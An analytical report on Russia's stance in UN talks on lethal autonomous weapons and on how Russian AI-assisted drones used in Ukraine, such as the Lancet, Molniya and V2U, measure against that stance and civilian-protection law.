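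The claim is plausible for some tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in a blurred picture, which software may do better than a frightened young operator. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. If operators choose a wrong target in one attack out of 20 and software does so in one out of 50, an army that uses the software to carry out 300 attacks instead of 100 will choose six wrong targets instead of five. Accuracy also does not protect civilians when the person choosing the target means to hit them, as UN investigators have accused Russian drone pilots of doing in Ukraine.

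Russia's claim is hardest to defend for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In September 2026 its delegate said that "already at this stage" Russia saw big advantages in them, according to the United Nations transcript. Yet Russian diplomats maintain that no LAWS exist. If so, their advantages, including any protection of civilians, are predicted rather than observed. The delegate may have been using the term loosely for AI weapons in general.

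Even if the claim is true, it is an argument only against banning all AI in weapons, which the main proposals would not do. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, an army could still use its most accurate software against tanks or missiles. Russia replies that states can address these concerns by following existing law in good faith. This assumes that states will act in good faith, which other governments would like some way to check.

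### Undefined terms and "responsible" AI

In June 2026 Russia wrote that it would be premature to discuss prohibitions before states share a "basic language". This argument is weak because negotiators commonly settle definitions while they draft a treaty. The consensus rule also lets a state withhold agreement on a definition and then cite the lack of one as a reason not to discuss prohibitions.

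Russia's argument that there are no agreed definitions became weaker on 4 September, when the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) with Russia's consent. The characterisation excludes weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target and the timing. Russia can still say that nobody has defined AI, but a treaty on LAWS would not need to define it.

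Russia also objects to the term "responsible" military AI, which comes largely from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Russia asks who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use is responsible. It suspects that the term's proponents want complete freedom for themselves and constraints for "undesirable" countries. Vorontsov complained of arrangements made "behind closed doors" and then presented to everyone else for approval.

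This argument has some merit. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to the first summit, in 2023, and other states could later cite a standard that Russia had no part in writing as a reason to deny it technology. However, China endorsed that summit's call to action, so the text was not purely Western. The summits' documents are also not binding.

Russia rejects the voluntary standards because "responsible" is too vague and has no standing in law, but this complaint supports the case for new rules, since the obvious remedy is a legal rule that all the parties negotiate. Russia also rejects such a rule as premature, and it has not said what evidence would make one timely.

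### Observers, votes and forums

Russia has also disputed procedure. A disagreement about the role of observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, led to their exclusion from part of the GGE's work in May 2023. In September 2026 the Russian delegate still complained of "politicized" accusations by observers in 2022 and 2023, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee's opening day. He accepted their participation in that committee on condition that they kept to their specialities and did not accuse any state party. Otherwise, he said, the decision to confirm the rules of procedure would be "null and void".

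Russia has voted against the resolutions on LAWS in the General Assembly, where the majority decides. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 163 states voted for the text, nine abstained, and only Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

Russia's preferred forums all work by consensus. It favours the GGE most because the group balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests" and includes the states that develop the technology. In its June 2026 paper, Russia also accepted a dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states, on questions that the GGE does not cover. Vorontsov had already suggested this in October 2025. Russia was even willing to discuss autonomy in the use of force, but the Commission can only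 deliberate and recommend, so a dialogue there could not produce a treaty.

Russia ruled out a new open-ended working group, partly because the UN is short of money, but it does not object to the format in general. In the speech rejecting new limits on AI weapons, Vorontsov also praised the working group on information security, took "particular pride" that Russia had initiated it, and looked forward to discussing legally binding agreements on the subject. Russia evidently does not think existing law is enough for every new technology.

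### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's report. The Russian delegate had said in September that the group should "remain a forum for discussions" and that Russia's position on regulation was unchanged.

Diplomats had expected Russia to object to observers speaking at the conference, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On the first morning, Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

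The talks on the mandate took place behind closed doors, and the main source for what Russia said there is Løvold, who favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the word "protocol" and, at about two in the morning, offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither was in the text.

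The table compares the result with the main proposals, using figures from Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
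| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The GGE therefore continues, with a new two-year mandate. Its old mandate, quoted in a CCW (2025) document, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The conference endorsed those elements, and the group must now write the instrument itself. The text must specify how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether IHL needs codifying and developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It next meets on 1 March 2027.

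The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. This is mostly true, since either can veto a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. But Russia had asked for a forum for discussions, and it accepted a group that must draft a text and address whether it should be binding, all by a fixed date. If Russia still thinks new rules are premature in 2028, it will have to block a finished text, which is more conspicuous than blocking wording in a mandate.

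### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for Russia's opposition is military advantage. Russia is adding AI to its weapons during a war, and its officers fear falling behind. Advocacy groups believe that it wants freedom to act, according to ABC News. This explains well why Russia objects to "prohibitions and restrictions", but not fully why it works so hard to stop others from negotiating, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Perhaps Russia expects a treaty to stigmatise its weapons even if it doesn't join.

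Distrust of Western rule-making fits the language of the 2026 paper and Russia's rejection of the REAIM summits, whose documents would have required little of Russia. It fits less well with the events of November, when Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the states that asked for a protocol within a year, the Non-Aligned Movement also called for binding rules, and the United States sided with Russia.

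Anna Nadibaidze offers a third explanation in *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). She argues that Russia's position also reflects its leaders' idea of their country as a great power, entitled to shape global rules as an equal of the United States. On this view, the forum itself matters because Russia has a veto in the GGE, where it sits with the other major developers, but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. Her explanation accounts well for the quarrels over who may speak and for Vorontsov's pride in a working group that Russia started. Its weakness is that almost anything a government does in a negotiation can look like a claim to status.

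Military advantage, distrust of the West and concern for status are compatible explanations, and a veto serves all three motives. Cases in which they predict different behaviour would help tell them apart. Suppose Brazil and India proposed a ban on munitions that choose their own targets after losing contact with the operator. Such a ban would hurt Russia militarily. If Russia's motive is military advantage, it would refuse the ban whoever proposed it. If the motive is distrust of the West, Russia should at least be willing to negotiate. If the motive is status, its answer should depend on whether it had a leading part in the drafting.

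If Russia were concerned only with advantage, it would have little reason to refuse a Western proposal that would restrict it little, as a promise to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions might. The delegation's instructions would be better evidence of Russia's motives. If they showed that the General Staff had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions" because of particular weapons, that would suggest Russia was seeking advantage.

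Russia's wish for binding rules on information security is the best test now available of whether identity or military advantage explains its position. Russia will consider new law in a process that it helped to create, which supports Nadibaidze's view. But Russia may also believe that the United States is stronger in cyberspace and has more to lose from limits there. On present evidence, military advantage probably explains what Russia refuses to accept, and identity explains much of how it argues.

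### The United States, India and China

The United States comes closest to Russia on substance. In a paper for the conference, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Unlike Russia, it wants the talks to produce a document, and it proposed a non-binding one that states could start to apply without waiting for ratification. It also told the preparatory committee that the GGE should work out in more detail how IHL applies and which measures states should take, while Russia puts more emphasis on leaving such measures to each state.

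India shares Russia's preference for the CCW and its fear that new rules might impede legitimate research. It also warned against stigmatising the technology and parallel sets of rules. But it said the "normative response" should keep pace with the technology, and it wanted states to discuss in the GGE how they carry out the agreed elements at home. Russia accepts such an exchange only if it is voluntary.

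China's stated position is the furthest of the three from Russia's. China told the committee that it supports the continuous development of rules within the CCW, and in October it abstained on the resolution that Russia and the United States opposed. It also asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which in November required Russia's agreement.

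## How the stated principles compare with weapons used in Ukraine

Most of the public evidence on whether Russian weapons meet Russia's stated principles comes from wreckage, combat footage and casualty records in Ukraine. Ukrainians collect most of the technical evidence, and their government has an interest in how other countries see Russian weapons.

Two Ukrainian sources appear in almost every account. One is the military intelligence directorate (HUR), which publishes lists of the parts it finds in Russian weapons. The other is Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist nicknamed "Flash", who has inspected captured drones and now advises President Volodymyr Zelensky. Western institutes that repeat their findings usually add analysis without examining the weapons themselves.

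### Drones that lock on to a chosen target

With most Russian AI drones, an operator chooses the target and the software locks on to it. Russia first used such software in the Lancet, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone finds a target, and a ground station selects it and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said in an interview that for the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such an attack told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person had steered the Lancet to the end.

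The Institute for the Study of War reported on footage from January 2024 that shows the software failing. A Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris that nobody had chosen as a target.

The Molniya, a small aircraft made of foam and plywood, is far more common than the Lancet. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya can lock on to a target. Their software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a bus, and continues the attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

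The pilots of these drones make their final choice of target when they lock on, usually late in the flight. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. If Russian cameras are no better, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches its target at most 18 seconds after its pilot locks on, and little on the ground is likely to change in that time.

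Defence Minister Belousov told war correspondents in June 2026 that Russian drones used AI for navigation and *avtozakhvat* (automatic lock-on), according to Vedomosti (2026). The term supports the narrower reading of the deliveries he had announced in December, but it does not rule out software that finds the target before locking on.

### The V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Its first known combat use was in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Beskrestnov thought Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

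HUR said in June 2025 that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets", as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. In the wreckage, HUR found a good camera, a drive large enough to hold pictures of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition, made by the American company Nvidia.

These parts show what the drone could do but do not prove that it selects targets, because a drone can use the same camera and computer just to navigate by landmarks. The drone's abilities also depend on effective training of its software, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

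CSIS cites a more telling report, that the V2U drone runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in a picture and sorts them into categories. CSIS also writes that the drone picks out targets by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, which is hard to reconcile with how YOLOv5 normally works. None of these accounts lists the categories, which would show what Russia trained the drone to attack.

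Early V2Us carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator fly the drone using its camera feed. Later V2Us had no modem. Beskrestnov said in Mezha's *New version of V2U, now fully AI-powered* that at least three had been found without one, and according to CSIS, the drones Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no external communication system.

A missing modem is good evidence because anyone with the wreckage can check it, and without a link nobody can approve or cancel an attack after launch. But it does not show whether the drone was searching for a target or flying to a fixed point its crew had programmed.

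In May 2025, when V2U drones still had modems, Beskrestnov reported that seven of them had formed a circle over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, then attacked vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS treats this as a case in which the drones left their planned mission and chose targets themselves.

Long War Journal more cautiously suggests that, if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have failed to tell civilians from soldiers, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. An operator could steer that version of the drone, so a person may have picked the market. The published accounts do not include flight data that would rule this out.

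### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article by Kramer (2026), reported what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded from the wreckage of this and other strikes in the city.

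They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that it would choose its exact target there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because, according to The Insider, it failed to get round a building next to the station.

Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, reported evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting. They carried Jetson Orin computers. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone would recognise and attack.

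Outsiders have confirmed part of this. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, which Nvidia identified from the pictures. But Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The code is the only direct evidence that the drone could select a target, and so far only Ukrainian descriptions of the code are public.

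Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. If she is right, the attack in Velykyi Burluk either killed no civilians or is not well enough established to count as a documented case.

In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the station and, by training the software, the kind of object to hit. The drone only had to select a particular tank. The GGE's exclusion for weapons whose users determine the specific target would apply to this drone if that target was the station, but not if it was the tank.

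The choice of the station was the legally important one, because petrol stations are civilian objects unless military use makes them targets. Ukrainian air defence officers said Russia was aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer found no clear reason for the choice.

### Long-range drones and missiles

Much less is known about autonomy in Russia's longer-range weapons. Tyson's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* cites a Ukrainian officer's claim that the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone, identifies targets by itself. According to The Insider, HUR said in August 2026 that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the new S-71M cruise missile. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same computer in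 several other weapons.

A study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN (2026) states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and continue after losing contact. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some can also search for and choose their own targets.

The study also notes that American Tomahawk missiles compared the ground with stored pictures as early as the 1980s. When a missile does this to reach a factory on its flight plan, the people who planned the flight chose the factory. Unless the MS001 and the S-71M had a working link, people made the last choice no later than the mission plan, but these accounts do not establish whether a plan specifies one building or a category of objects.

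### The weapons against Russia's own standards

The table compares three of these cases, and drones steered by cable, with five of the measures that Russia lists in its UN papers. Russia firmly requires only one of the five measures, the power to intervene, so a weapon that lacks one of the others does not strictly breach its position.

| | Lancet and ordinary Molniya | V2U without a modem | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Drone steered by cable |
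|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last human choice of target | When the operator locks on | At launch or before | The station and type of object, before launch | Until impact |
| Power to intervene | Met while the link works | Apparently breached | Apparently breached | Met |
| Limit on types of target | Left to the operator | Unknown | Met, but the type was civilian | Left to the operator |
| Limit on area and time | Left to the operator | Unknown | Area met, time unknown | Area met by the cable's length; time left to the operator |
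| Realistic testing | Some, results unknown | Unknown | Not met, if the strikes were the tests | Unknown |
| Trained operators | Varies | Unknown | Unknown | Varies |

The V2U without a modem and the Zaporizhzhia drone most clearly conflict with Russia's own position, because no operator can stop them in flight. Russia could reconcile them with that position only by counting an onboard program as the "upper-level control system".

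The limits on targets and area worked in Zaporizhzhia in a narrow technical sense, in that the drone flew to one station to hit one type of object. A serious weakness in Russia's list is that a commander can use the same limits to direct a weapon at civilian property.

Testing is harder to judge. The Tyuvik is a light attack drone that locks on to targets its operator has chosen. According to the Institute for the Study of War, its developers first presented and tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production 11 months later. This timeline suggests at least some trials before mass production, but it doesn't show what they measured.

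Russia seems to have done much of its training of the V2U and the autonomous Molniya in combat. Beskrestnov said that Russia was training the V2U's software by using it. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality, and Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones on the city since May. Tests protect civilians only if they take place before the weapon is used where it could hit people.

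CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a product of the Russian company Kronshtadt that lets military units retrain a drone's recognition software on their own pictures, with one version for units in the field. It is unclear who, if anyone, retests the software after units retrain it.

Operators' training varies widely. CSIS describes volunteer schools with courses of two to three months, and Rubicon, a Defence Ministry centre whose instructors also fight. It also cites reports of contract soldiers who go to the front after three weeks of training in total. These accounts don't show whether the crews that launch V2Us know what the software is likely to misidentify. That knowledge matters more when the crew has no link to the weapon, because they cannot correct a mistake after launch.

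### What the casualty figures count

Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The mission counted 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, so deaths rose by 155 percent, and deaths and injuries together rose by 120 percent. Mako gives the same 2025 figures and the 120 percent rise in his commentary for the Lieber Institute.

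The UN total covers both sides, though Mako presents the figures as part of the harm done by Russian drones. One of the mission's examples is a woman killed in Russian-occupied Horlivka. An earlier UN report counts 395 people killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones from February 2022 to April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties, or 334 killed and 2,353 injured, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*.

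If the share was similar in 2025, Russian drones killed or injured roughly 3,400 of that year's 3,865 victims. Mako's point about the scale of the harm therefore still holds after the correction.

For the earlier report, UN investigators verified individual cases, visited places such as Kherson, and interviewed survivors, witnesses and medical staff, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Relentless drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The UN mission counts only casualties it can verify, so the real numbers are probably higher.

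But the figures combine drones steered by radio, drones steered by cable and drones that lock on to a target. The mission also counts loitering munitions together with missiles as long-range weapons, which killed 682 people and injured 4,443 in 2025, so a victim of a V2U could be counted under either drones or long-range weapons. The figures therefore cannot be used to calculate how many civilians autonomous weapons harmed.

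### Russia's response

Russian state media have treated the reports of autonomy as good news. When Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine with the V2U and the new Molniya, RT (2026) reported it and said in the headline that Russia had long used such technology. Its experts praised the results. In October the Defence Ministry's channel, Zvezda (2026), quoted Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, who heads a robotics institute, on the advantage of a drone that decides without waiting for its operator. On the same channel in 2023, Osadchuk had ruled out letting AI use weapons.

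These reports do not confirm what the drones can do, because RT was repeating a Ukrainian's claims. A remark by Deputy Defence Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov is stronger evidence. On 28 August 2026 he said the forces were paying special attention to AI modules that can find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik (2026). This goes well beyond Belousov's account of two months earlier and is hard to reconcile with Trushin's description of AI as the operator's assistant.

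Yevkurov may have been referring to modules for interceptors, small drones that chase other drones, which he had just mentioned. In that case, the targets would be uncrewed machines rather than people. Sputnik presents the remark as one about attack drones in general, and his reported words do not make clear which he meant.

Moscow routinely denies that its forces deliberately attack civilians, and it accuses Ukraine of doing so. Russian authorities reported that Ukrainian attacks killed 253 civilians and injured 1,872 inside Russia in 2025, but the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine could not verify this because it has no access to Russia. Such casualties would matter, but they have no bearing on whether Russia's drones comply with the law.

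### Drones on a cable

Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot cut the link to the pilot. Russia turned to them in 2024 while its machine vision was still unreliable, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Pilots have about as much control over these drones as a person can have over a flying weapon, because they see the target until impact and can turn the drone away at any time.

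Russian forces have nevertheless used these drones to hunt civilians, a practice known as a "human safari", Mako writes for the Lieber Institute. He adds that UN and Human Rights Watch investigators describe drone attacks on civilians as widespread and systematic, and that the attacks may amount to crimes against humanity.

No machine chose the victims of these attacks, so the attacks are evidence about the conduct of pilots and their commanders rather than about autonomy. They do show that keeping a human operator in the loop is not enough to protect civilians.

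Mako concludes more broadly that Russia's AI-enhanced weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to strengthen it. His evidence does not support this. His casualty figures do not separate weapons with AI from those without it, and he himself writes that a human commander still makes the final decision to engage. He argues more convincingly that technical safeguards cannot restrain an army that intends to hit civilians.

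Software trained to attack only battle tanks might have spared the people whom these pilots hunted, but the Russian army would still decide what to train it on. If the Ukrainian findings are right, the army trained software used in Zaporizhzhia to attack propane tanks.

### What would count as evidence about autonomy

Researchers cannot tell from rising casualties whether autonomy makes drones more or less dangerous to civilians, because the number of attacks changes too. They would need to compare how many civilians are harmed per attack by drones with and without an operator, when the targets and places are similar.

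The V2U comes close to allowing a comparison of strikes with and without a human operator. Russia used a version with a modem and then one without, apparently with much the same body and warhead. If investigators knew how many of each flew over the same districts and whom they hit, they could estimate the effect of removing the operator. They would have to allow for better software, changes in Ukrainian defences and the departure of residents. They would also need to know how often operators intervened when they could, because removing the modem would make no difference if operators never used it.

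Individual attacks can also provide evidence about the effects of autonomy. If a recording showed the software labelling a bus as a troop carrier when the picture was clear enough for a person to see the mistake, that would be evidence that autonomy had caused harm. A drone that abandoned an attack because it recognised an ambulance would be evidence in autonomy's favour, especially if pilots shown the same picture would have continued.

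The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are mixed evidence. People sent the drone to a petrol station, where an attack could have killed civilians whether a person or software guided it. But these three people died because the drone flew into a wall, which a pilot with a clear video feed might have avoided. The crash was a navigation failure, so it does not show how well the software recognises targets. If Ukraine published the code it says it recovered, outside engineers could run it on pictures of ordinary streets and count how often it mistakes other objects for propane tanks.
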